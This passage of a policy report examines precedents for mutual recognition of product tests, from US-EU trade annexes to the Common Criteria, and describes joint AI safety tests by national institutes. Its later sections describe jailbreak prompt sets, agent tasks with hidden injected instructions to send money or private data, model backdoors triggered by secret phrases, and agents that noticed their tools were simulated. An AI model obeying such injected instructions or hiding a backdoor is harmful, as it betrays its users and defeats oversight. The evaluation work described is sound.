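Electromagnetic compatibility means that a device neither disturbs other equipment with electrical interference nor malfunctions because of interference from it. The trial period was used well under this annex and the one on telecommunications equipment. Each side had to accept and evaluate test reports from the other's laboratories, so regulators read real reports before they had to rely on them. They could ask for more information only about omissions, inconsistencies or departures from the rules, and they had to respond within six weeks.

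By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 testing bodies for telecommunications equipment and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. In February 2003 the Joint Committee's *Decision No 23/2003* (2003) removed a testing body from the agreement's lists. NIST still vets American bodies that want to test against the EU's interference rules, nominates them to the European Commission and monitors them.

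These were relatively easy sectors. Telecommunications equipment from different makers has to work together, so the industry already used many international standards. The EU was also relaxing its rules in 1998 to let manufacturers declare their own equipment compliant, which made foreign laboratories less important. The OECD noted that agreements of this kind are most feasible in lightly regulated markets, where companies need them least.

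The annex on recreational craft, mainly leisure boats, was simple too, but American exporters showed little interest in it and kept using their long-standing arrangements with European testing bodies. The annex covered only safety, and it stopped operating in 2006 after the EU added requirements on emissions and noise. An AI agreement tied to a particular set of tests could lapse in the same way, and probably sooner, because the tests change often.

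#### Electrical safety

Most electrical equipment in American workplaces needs approval from an independent laboratory recognised by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. In the EU, manufacturers can themselves declare that most such products comply, so American exporters already had easy access to the European market. The annex mainly offered benefits to European exporters, and OSHA would have to do much of the work.

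The annex required European governments to send OSHA a full assessment of each laboratory they proposed, following OSHA's procedures. OSHA was supposed to rely on those governments for the on-site reviews, but it insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, and in October 2000 it began charging for the visits. OSHA was unhappy that the EU had forwarded applications from 15 member states with little review and mostly in languages other than English. It rejected several over language or missing information. The OECD thought a joint committee working in good faith could have solved these problems.

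The EU gave up waiting in January 2003. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) accused the United States of failing to follow the agreed procedures, and complained in particular that OSHA would not rely on the European on-site reviews. (The OECD study states that neither side ever suspended the annex, but the Council's decision did so "in whole".)

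The negotiators had tried to protect the electrical annex by linking it to the easier telecommunications and interference annexes, which were to leave their trial periods only after a "representative number" of testing bodies had been accepted for electrical safety. Those two annexes went into operation in 2000 anyway, but the electrical annex never did.

The European Commission then asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations, as the EU does. OSHA rejected the request in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). American law required OSHA to show, with substantial evidence, that any new system would give workers "a high degree of protection", and OSHA found no such evidence. It also worried that manufacturers have a financial interest in passing their own products and don't have to prove they are competent to test them.

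The evidence against self-declaration was not strong either. UL, one of the recognised laboratories, reported safety deficiencies in 63% of more than 25,000 investigations of installed equipment that had no independent certification. UL did not explain its method, and it sells the testing that self-declaration would make unnecessary. UL and other laboratories also reported that many products failed when manufacturers first submitted them. The Commission replied that manufacturers who tested their own prototypes would find and fix such faults too, but had no data to support this. A group of European market inspectors had found more or less serious faults in about two-thirds of the products they checked, and possible serious danger in 5–10%. The inspectors did not explain their method or give the underlying data in their report.

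Nobody had valid statistics showing which system injured fewer workers, so the legal burden of proof decided the matter. AI regulators also lack such evidence and could easily end up in the same position.

Cost also mattered. OSHA estimated that it would spend $360 million a year policing products that manufacturers themselves declared compliant, compared with about $1 million for overseeing the testing laboratories. Its entire budget was about $558 million. The $1 million figure understates the full cost of the existing system because it leaves out what manufacturers pay the laboratories. But OSHA would have had to find the money for policing, and it also lacked the legal power to recall or ban unsafe products.

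OSHA accepts foreign test data by another route. A laboratory it recognises can use reports from foreign laboratories in an international scheme for electrical products, as long as the recognised laboratory makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it. Similarly, one AI institute could check another's prompts, model answers and logs and then issue its own judgement. This would not require a treaty obliging it to accept the other's conclusion.

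The dispute has continued. The Commission proposed a new agreement on product testing in October 2019, according to the German electrical industry association ZVEI (2023). ZVEI also complained that American laboratories often do not recognise one another's certificates. Orgalim (2023), which represents European manufacturers, wanted OSHA to tell local American authorities that they should treat all recognised laboratories as interchangeable. Even if OSHA recognised a foreign laboratory, a local inspector could therefore still prefer a more familiar mark.

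#### Medical devices

For medical devices, it was unclear whether a regulator would give up work it considered essential. The EU let manufacturers declare the compliance of lower-risk devices, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certified them all. The two sides also classified risks somewhat differently, so the annex needed a 21-page table of device types. The annex excluded high-risk devices, and the FDA was unwilling to change its approach even to low-risk ones.

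The regulators never finished the planned confidence-building work, and the annex lapsed in 2003. By 2012 the European Commission considered that other cooperation between the regulators had replaced it. The FDA can still recognise foreign laboratories on its own initiative, which may recover some of the savings without obliging it to accept anything.

### How the FDA came to rely on European inspections

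The drug annex covers inspections that check whether factories follow good manufacturing practice, the rules on matters such as hygiene, equipment and record-keeping. Accepting another regulator's inspection report requires more trust than accepting a measurement, because inspectors have to decide what to look at and how serious a problem is. Evaluators make similar judgements when they search for dangerous abilities in an AI model.

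For this reason, the 1998 *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* required more than competent laboratories. Each side had to find the other's regulatory system equivalent, meaning similar enough for inspection reports to show whether a factory met the relevant requirements. The procedures did not have to be identical.

The FDA did not reach that finding during the three-year trial. It believed it had to review each member state's laws, institutions and practices as well as the EU's directives. It wanted European officials to take part in joint training and inspections, and complained that it had too little money for the extra work. One FDA official said the agency had "refused to compromise its mission of protecting health for balance of trade purposes". Some American experts suspected that the Commission also lacked enthusiasm, because a close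 look might reveal inconsistent standards among EU member states.

The assessment restarted in 2014, and Britain's medicines regulator agreed to lead the EU team in 2015, according to *MRA*, a news item on a website about drug-manufacturing rules. FDA staff observed audits in which officials from some European countries examined another country's inspectorate. They saw how each inspectorate worked and how strictly the Europeans judged one another.

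The US and the EU agreed on an amended annex in March 2017. In June the Commission confirmed that the FDA could carry out inspections at a level equivalent to the EU's. In August the FDA signed a confidentiality agreement with the Commission and the European Medicines Agency. Regulators need full inspection reports to judge one another's work, and those reports can contain trade secrets. The amended annex took effect on 1 November 2017, by which time the FDA had recognised eight national authorities.

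The FDA assessed the rest one by one. According to FDA guidance, EU law sets the overall requirements but leaves countries some discretion in applying them. The EU had to assess only one American agency, while the FDA had to assess 28 European authorities. Germany was the 27th to be recognised and Slovakia the last, on 11 July 2019. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the whole process took five years.

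Both sides kept some protection during this period. The FDA could withhold recognition from an authority until it was satisfied. The agreement could lapse if the FDA had not assessed every member state by 15 July 2019, as RAPS's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact* reported. The EU held back one of the main benefits for American exporters by requiring drug companies to keep testing batches of American medicines on arrival until the FDA had recognised all the member states' authorities. Brennan (2019), in *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections*, reported that companies could stop this testing in July 2019.

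The FDA also had its own reason to cooperate. It wanted to send fewer inspectors to Europe and more to countries where it thought the risks were higher, The Center for Biosimilars reported. But progress beyond ordinary human medicines has been slow. The partners were due to consider adding veterinary medicines by July 2019, but didn't announce the addition until May 2023. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* page lists all 27 current member states as assessed for human medicines but only 18 for veterinary ones.

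### Chemical tests with a shared method

Governments can avoid much of this difficulty if they agree on the test method first. The OECD did this for chemicals with its Mutual Acceptance of Data system. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* explains that a participating country must accept safety data from any other participant if the laboratory followed two sets of common rules. The OECD Test Guidelines specify how to run each test, such as a test of whether a chemical is poisonous to fish. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how the laboratory plans, records and stores its work, and government inspectors check that the laboratory complies.

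A company can therefore run one study and submit it everywhere. Each government still decides what the data mean and whether to allow the chemical, so two countries can accept the same study and reach opposite decisions. The OECD has estimated the system's net savings at more than €309 million a year. Sharing studies also reduces the number of animals used in testing.

The system is open to countries outside the OECD. By 2020, seven had joined in full: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China, one of the world's largest chemical producers, was not among them.

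The OECD's guidelines may be a better model for AI than the US–EU agreement, because a common test procedure would make results comparable as well as save work. Institutes could agree on how to run a chemical-weapons test on a model without agreeing on how high a score should block its release. But the OECD's guidelines cover fairly stable laboratory techniques, while AI evaluators are still finding better ways to bring out what a model can do.

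### Accreditation of laboratories

Both approaches need a way to tell whether a laboratory is competent. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 17025, which covers a laboratory's staff, equipment, impartiality and records. It also requires the laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose and to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory meets the standard and approves it for a specified list of tests.

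The accreditation bodies recognise one another through an arrangement long run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). They review each other's work, much as the national laboratories in the CIPM's arrangement do. ILAC had 90 full members at the time of the OECD's study and has since merged with the International Accreditation Forum to form Global Accreditation Cooperation. The signatories include China's national accreditor, CNAS; A2LA and NIST's NVLAP in the United States; and Germany's DAkkS, France's COFRAC and Britain's UKAS.

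All three sides therefore already have accreditors that accept one another's judgement of laboratories. This mutual acceptance is useful but does not bind regulators. When companies proposed that OSHA accept tests from laboratories accredited under ILAC's arrangement, OSHA replied that it would first have to establish that those laboratories were as effective as the ones it recognised itself. It also objected that the proposal left out factory inspections.

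Accreditation would not settle the main uncertainties in AI testing either. An accreditor could check that an institute kept its logs, controlled its software versions and followed its written procedure, but would find it much harder to judge how good the institute's staff were at eliciting a model's capabilities.

### Why some annexes worked

Risk explains part of the pattern. Regulators readily accepted foreign tests of telecommunications equipment but resisted giving up control over medical devices and medicines. Yet the annex on medicines, which are among the most strictly regulated products in the agreement, now works, although the high stakes delayed recognition by many years. Common standards also explain only part of the pattern, since electrical equipment has many international standards too.

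An explanation based on the regulators' own interests fits the cases better. OSHA faced extra work and legal risk for the benefit of European exporters, and the FDA saw the original drug annex similarly. By 2017 the FDA could use European reports to free its inspectors for work it considered more urgent. Trade officials had signed the agreement but could not make it work without the cooperation of the agencies that would take the blame for an unsafe product.

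The amended drug annex, which succeeded, also gave the regulator more control over whom it trusted. It let the FDA assess each authority and recognise it when it was ready, whereas the electrical annex required OSHA to rely on European governments' reviews of laboratories that OSHA had not visited. Six annexes are too few to show which of these changes mattered most, especially as several happened together.

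CAISI has a small budget, so it might gain a lot from using other institutes' results. But American testing of AI models is voluntary, so CAISI has no compulsory test to waive in return for a foreign one. It would also need close access to any laboratory it relied on. The FDA took five years to assess 28 authorities in friendly countries that shared a body of law. American officials would probably want to see at least as much of a Chinese laboratory's work, and one of the main candidates, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List.

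## Common Criteria: recognising security evaluations of software, with China outside

Computer security has had a shared evaluation method, the Common Criteria, and a recognition arrangement since the late 1990s. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and the chips in passports. It is the nearest precedent for AI safety evaluation because, in both fields, evaluators have to search for weaknesses that the developer missed, and one team may find more than another.

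### How an evaluation works

A company that wants to certify a firewall first writes a security target, a document that identifies the exact product and lists the security claims to check, for example that only administrators can change the firewall's settings. The company can choose its own claims or follow a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for a category of products. All firewalls certified against the same profile have met the same requirements, but if two companies wrote their own claims, their certificates may cover very different things.

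A licensed laboratory, often a private firm that the developer pays, then examines the documents, tests the security functions and looks for flaws that an attacker could exploit. It reports to a national certification body, which checks that the laboratory applied the method correctly and issues the certificate. The American certification body, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), is part of the National Security Agency.

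The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels. At level 2 the laboratory relies on testing and a fairly general description of the design. From level 4 it also examines source code, and at level 7 the developer must provide mathematical proofs about the design. Common Criteria India, the Indian government's certification site, warns that a higher level means the claims were checked more extensively, not necessarily that the product is more secure. A firewall with modest claims can therefore get a high level.

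A separate scale from 1 to 5 grades how thoroughly the laboratory searched for exploitable flaws and how capable an attacker it assumed. With a similar scale for elicitation, a reader could tell whether an AI model's low score on a hacking test came from a day of simple prompting or a month of expert work.

### The recognition arrangement

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, governments accept one another's certificates, but each decides which products must have one. The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Some members issue certificates (18 did in March 2023), and the rest only accept them. The portal's *Members of the CCRA* lists the United States, Sweden and Turkey among the issuers, and Austria among the countries that only accept.

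Singapore left the arrangement in 2015 because it could not adequately staff its certification scheme. It returned a year later as a country that only accepted certificates, and began issuing them in 2019. A similar choice between only accepting test results and also issuing them would suit AI, since many governments could use the results without being able to run an institute.

Members check one another through "shadow certification", in which foreign experts follow a certification body's work on a real product. A procedure on the Common Criteria Portal (2004) requires a team of at least two qualified experts, who prepare, visit the site and write a report. They mainly assess how well the certification body supervises its laboratories. Other members can ask to send observers.

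The arrangement lets a government refuse, on national security grounds, to recognise a certificate for a use that involves classified information, as its earlier text on the Common Criteria Portal also did. The refusal applies only to that use, so a government may accept a firewall in a tax office but not in a defence ministry. An AI arrangement would probably need a similar exemption, but it would matter more because much of what the American and British institutes test for is a national security matter.

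### Why members lowered the limit in 2014

Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4. In September 2014, 26 governments ratified a new version of the agreement that lowered the general limit to level 2, with a three-year transition. Recognition up to level 4 remained possible only for products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, which governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together.

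When a certificate is above the limit, other members still recognise the result up to the limit, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. If a German laboratory evaluates a product at level 5 without a collaborative profile, an American buyer can therefore treat it as having passed level 2.

The members' official aim was to raise the general security of certified products without making them more expensive or delaying their release. They wanted results to be "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective", and hoped that joint profiles would save manufacturers from certifying a product several times against slightly different national requirements. The first profiles, published in February 2015, covered disk encryption, network devices and firewalls. Not everyone in industry welcomed the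 process. In *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), an evaluator at the testing company atsec did not oppose joint profiles in principle, but complained that he had received no answer to the long list of concerns he had sent to the chair of the arrangement's management committee ten months earlier.

The new limit removed automatic recognition from the evaluations that depend most on an evaluator's judgement, although the official explanation does not mention distrust of foreign laboratories. A government abroad can hardly check how carefully a laboratory read thousands of lines of source code. A joint profile reduces this problem by specifying in advance what the laboratory has to do.

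European practice suggests that trust mattered too. A smaller group of European countries had its own arrangement, SOG-IS, which CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* mentions as an alternative to the worldwide one. Its members recognised certificates as high as level 7 for smart cards and similar devices. They could do so because they had fewer laboratories to assess and had worked out detailed common methods for attacking those devices.

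AI institutes could expect a similar division. Many governments might accept one another's results on a fixed set of questions. They would probably accept the results of an open-ended search for dangerous abilities only if they knew the testing institute's staff and methods well or had written much of the procedure together.

### China uses the same standard

China has had a national version of the Common Criteria, GB/T 18336, since 2001. Its standards committee adopted the current edition on 25 April 2024, to take effect that November, according to Digital Policy Alert. Code of China's *GB/T 18336.2-2024* (2024) lists it as identical to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 15408, the international text of the Common Criteria. The EU's certification rules also cite the 2022 edition. ISO/IEC (2026) has since published a newer edition.

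A Chinese laboratory and a German one can therefore evaluate the same firewall against the same requirements at the same level. But China is not a member of the recognition arrangement, so no member has agreed to accept the Chinese certificate, and China has not agreed to accept the German one. The shared standard makes the two reports easier to compare, but it does not let either government inspect the other's laboratories or assure it about what the other would do with any flaws its laboratories found.

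#### Source code and national testing

In 2008 China, citing security, announced that 13 kinds of security product would need a Chinese certificate. American, European and Japanese officials objected, partly because they feared that Chinese laboratories would demand source code. China delayed the rule until 2010 and limited it to government purchasing. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law required critical network equipment and specialised security products to pass testing or certification by qualified bodies before sale.

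Western evaluators ask for source code too. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires applicants to provide it where necessary, with safeguards against disclosure. The disagreement is about who reads it. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2017 that China's main evaluation centre, CNITSEC, was run by the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. A Chinese company could raise the same objection to NIAP, which belongs to an American intelligence agency. In both countries, if an evaluator finds a flaw, its colleagues in intelligence might prefer to exploit it rather than have it fixed.

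Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. China says this helps manage security risks, while foreign critics fear that Chinese intelligence services will learn about the flaws before a fix exists. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires rapid reporting, but only of severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

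#### Backdoors

In 2012 the US House intelligence committee concluded that independent testing could not settle its suspicions about the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. It argued that finding every serious flaw in a complex product was a huge task, and that finding a backdoor, a flaw deliberately hidden by a clever insider, was close to impossible.

Huawei responded by funding a centre in Britain where staff examined its source code, supervised by a board that included British security officials. In 2018 the board reported that the centre still could not be confident that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks. Chinese officials have made similar accusations against American products. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 AI chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors.

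In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let it act on such suspicions without finding a flaw. The proposal covers "non-technical" risks, including the chance that a foreign government could make a supplier conceal vulnerabilities in its product, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026). CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* reports that the Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, partly based on that country's laws on reporting vulnerabilities. Suppliers designated as high-risk could not obtain EU cybersecurity certificates, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese supplier with that designation would be ineligible even if its product met every technical requirement.

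Tests are even less reliable for ruling out backdoors in AI than in ordinary software. A programmer can at least read source code line by line, but nobody can reliably tell from a language model's billions of parameters whether it will behave differently when it meets a secret phrase. A good score on a shared test would therefore do little to reassure a government that suspected a foreign developer of planting a backdoor. The test could still show how capable the model was at a particular dangerous task.

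### The main criticisms and the EU's replies

Britain, one of the countries that created the Common Criteria, stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security and that British developers and buyers had shown little demand for certificates. The centre put more weight on good product design and quick responses to threats. Britain still accepts other members' certificates.

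The EU still uses the Common Criteria method but has replaced its members' separate schemes with a single one, the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. According to atsec's *One year of EUCC*, national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. Private companies can now act as certification bodies, but they need extra authorisation to issue high-assurance certificates.

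#### Paperwork

Critics complain that laboratories spend too much effort checking documents and too little attacking the product. The EUCC requires independent functional testing and a vulnerability assessment for every product, and does not let manufacturers assess their own products. National authorities must also select at least 4% of certificates each year for further checks. However, a laboratory can still test only the claims in the security target, so a product can pass and still be insecure in ways those claims don't cover.

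This criticism applies less to AI, because evaluators can learn little from design documents about what a language model can do and have to test it directly. The related problem of narrow claims still applies. For example, a certificate that a model refuses questions about nerve agents would be no evidence about hacking.

#### Cost and delay

Developers pay for the laboratory's time and may have to wait for a certificate before they can sell to a government. The 2014 reform and the EUCC are both meant to cut duplicate work. Under the EUCC, a laboratory can reuse relevant results from earlier evaluations, including those of certified components that a product depends on. For example, a laboratory evaluating an application that runs on a certified smart-card chip can build on the chip's evaluation.

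How much delay matters for AI evaluations depends on the kind of test. An institute can rerun an automated question set quickly, but a study of how much a model helps human volunteers takes much longer. If an evaluation took three months and the developer replaced its model every four, each model would have a certificate for only one month before its replacement. Reusing evaluation results is also riskier for AI, because a company that builds a product on a tested open-weight model may retrain it, which can remove the behaviour that the first evaluator measured.

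#### One version at a time

A certificate applies to a specific version of a product. A June 2026 entry in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable collection of certificates, lists a two-year certificate for Juniper's Junos OS 24.2R2 on one series of network switches. EUCC certificates can normally last up to five years. Products sold under an EUCC certificate must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated, so a company that fixes a security flaw may lose the benefit of its certificate.

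The EU's main way of handling changes to certified products is to treat minor and major ones differently. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a minor change does not weaken the assurance the certificate gives and requires only a maintenance report. A major change might weaken that assurance, so it requires re-evaluation. Fixing an exploitable flaw counts as a major change, and a collection of small changes can too. If the original certification covered the company's procedure for issuing patches, the company can release an urgent fix immediately and send it for re-evaluation within five working days.

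This criticism applies most strongly to AI. A software engineer can often show that a new menu does not affect the encryption code, but a developer who retrains a language model to be friendlier may also change how often it refuses dangerous requests, and cannot rule this out without testing. Almost every retraining would count as a major change under the EU's definition. Filters outside the model are easier to separate, so the rule for urgent patches might work for them. A developer could block a newly discovered trick at once and have an institute retest the whole system afterwards.

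#### Recognition outside the EU

The EUCC also sets conditions for recognising certificates from outside the EU. The issuing country needs an independent public authority that can investigate and penalise companies, an independent accreditation body, and an adequate procedure for handling vulnerabilities. For high-assurance certificates, it must also join a system of mutual inspection equivalent to the EU's, in which experts visit certification bodies at least every five years and may interview laboratory staff. The high category starts at grade 3 on the scale for vulnerability searches. Without a joint profile, the worldwide arrangement recognises certificates only up to level 2, which includes a grade 2 search, so the EU's extra requirement starts just above that limit.

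Even within the EU, national accreditors still needed to harmonise how they approved EUCC laboratories, so European Accreditation's *Workshop on Regulation (EU) 2024/482* announced a meeting in April 2026. If the EU applied the same conditions to AI, neither CnAISDA nor CAISI would qualify as the responsible authority, because neither can penalise a developer.

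## Three joint tests by the international network of institutes

The AI institutes began testing models together before any government had agreed to recognise another's results. Members of the Network have published three joint exercises, carried out in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Such exercises could show how far apart the institutes' results are, as a key comparison does for laboratories' measurements of the kilogram. But only the November 2024 pilot gave scores from several institutes on the same test, and it tested schoolwork rather than dangerous abilities.

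The United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Members dropped "safety" from the name around the time of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members said they wanted to concentrate on the science of measurement. The American institute also has political aims. It takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Given the last of those aims, the United States is unlikely to invite a Chinese institute to join.

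### The 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public question sets. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says the institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably so easy that they would not tell good models apart, but mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

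On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples. Yet Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, while Britain measured 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so about three-fifths of the errors it had first recorded were due to its testing setup.

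The British and American scores were still 1.6 points apart. The institutes gave uncertainties of ±0.6 and ±0.5 points, which match the standard errors expected from GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Both teams asked the same questions, so any luck in the choice of questions affected both scores and largely cancels out of the gap. The 95% margin on the gap is therefore smaller than the 1.6 points or so it would be if the two errors were independent, and some difference in method probably remained.

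On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately used different prompts. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gives.

| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed and tuned to the test | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
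| Britain | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The American and British scores differ by 9.4 points, about nine times the 95% margin of error. Both scores are correct for the prompts used. The members found it more informative to report the range of scores across prompting strategies than to pick one. Only the American institute ran MMMLU, so that part of the pilot compared languages rather than laboratories. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, perhaps partly because the worked examples were all in English.

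Singapore corrected its result after seeing the others, which a key comparison would not have allowed. Sharing logs was a good way to find bugs, but the resulting agreement on GSM8K is weak evidence that the three institutes would agree on a new test. The members discussed registering their methods in advance, which would make later agreement more convincing.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

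The February 2025 exercise tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks (which try to trick a model into breaking its instructions), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, though for some languages they translated only part of the set.

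Anyone repeating the exercise would have trouble choosing the right model file. Vij and colleagues give the size of both models as 20–30 billion parameters, but the open-weight versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion. They also label the results "Model A" and "Model B" without saying which is which.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own testing software. A third language model graded the answers, then people at the participating institutes did, and the headline figures use the human grades. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average across the languages, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable, and no language was more than about 10–15% behind English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks and, in most languages, strongest on intellectual property. On privacy, answers in English did worse than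 those in other languages, trailing the best by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B.

Each institute graded answers in the languages its staff knew, so a difference between languages could reflect stricter graders, a less safe model or both. In one case, the models gave similar answers in French and English about how to disable copyright protection, but only the French reviewer thought the answer detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. But the human verdicts were not very stable. Korea's four reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and sometimes a reviewer changed a verdict on a second reading.

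#### What the AI grader missed

The AI grader disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages the rate was 5% or less. These figures seem to include disagreements over whether an answer counted as a refusal, since France found 97% agreement on acceptability alone. The most common problem was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The grader often treated the warning as sufficient.

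Japan published a full breakdown for 400 of the prompts, which shows how misleading a simple disagreement rate can be.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people judged unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Number of those the AI grader caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers, according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable answers, according to the AI grader | 89.8% | 97.3% |

For Model 1, the grader and the reviewers disagreed about acceptability in only 10% of cases, but the grader missed almost half of the unacceptable answers. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted, so its errors all went in the same direction and adding more prompts would not have averaged them out. The grader also shrank the gap between the two models from 12.8 points to 7.5. The reviewers could see the grader's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced them, so the grader's true error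 rate could be higher.

The grader could also apply different standards in different languages. It accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, and the grader tended to miss them when the refusal itself didn't come at the start of the answer.

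#### The Japanese and Australian runs

Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese ones twice, and judged the results consistent enough to report a single run per language. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments, to see whether the environment changed the results.

This was the closest the exercise came to testing reproducibility, but Vij and colleagues do not compare the Japanese and Australian scores with Singapore's. Japan reported that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Australia found acceptability rates of 65% and 67% for the two models' Mandarin answers to the jailbreak prompts. The Japanese figures support the finding that safeguards against jailbreaks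 are weaker outside English, but they do not show how much the computing environment affected the results.

#### Prompts that changed their meaning

One prompt meant to test respect for copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for speakers in Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the law and culture facing Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright in Canada expired on 1 January 2016. A model that supplied the poem would break no Canadian copyright, so the prompt did not test respect for copyright there. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, the poem is protected until the end of 2035, so an answer that is acceptable in Canada could fail there. Institutes that want comparable scores would have to drop such prompts or state which country's law the marking scheme assumes.

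Translation altered other prompts. An English prompt about forging handwriting became, in Malay, a request to copy handwriting, which sounds much more innocent. Models also did not always answer in the language of the question. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score is based on very few answers in Cantonese. Vij and colleagues concluded that prompts need adapting to each culture. That makes a test more realistic but makes it harder to argue that two countries have run the same test.

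### AI agents, fraud and leaked data

In July 2025, all nine members other than the United States tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led separate tests on hacking.

Singapore's strand had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In 38, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent opened contained hidden instructions to send money or private data to someone else. In the other 25, the agent had to detect a risk by itself, such as a password in a text that the user wanted to post online. All the tools were simulated, and some agents detected this. For example, one produced a false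 identity and added that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically".

Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages (range 33–57%). Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed 23% (range 14–35%). These rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent passed a harmful task by refusing it but failed a harmless one if it refused or could not use the tools. France's institute therefore found the overall pass rate extremely hard to interpret. Canada's institute found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

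The published analyses differ even on the English baseline. Model A's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's analysis, 59.5% in Korea's and 60% in France's. Some of the analysts may have left out tasks that reviewers could not classify, which would raise the rate.

Most results came from a single run, and with 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 points. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), Canada's institute later urged evaluators to report such margins.

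#### When a grader's errors cancel out

Two AI graders assessed the agents this time. One disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. On most kinds of task, both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

Japan's analysis shows how a grader can get the right total for the wrong reasons. The table shows how many English tasks one agent passed.

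| Type of task | Tasks | Passed, according to people | Passed, according to the AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
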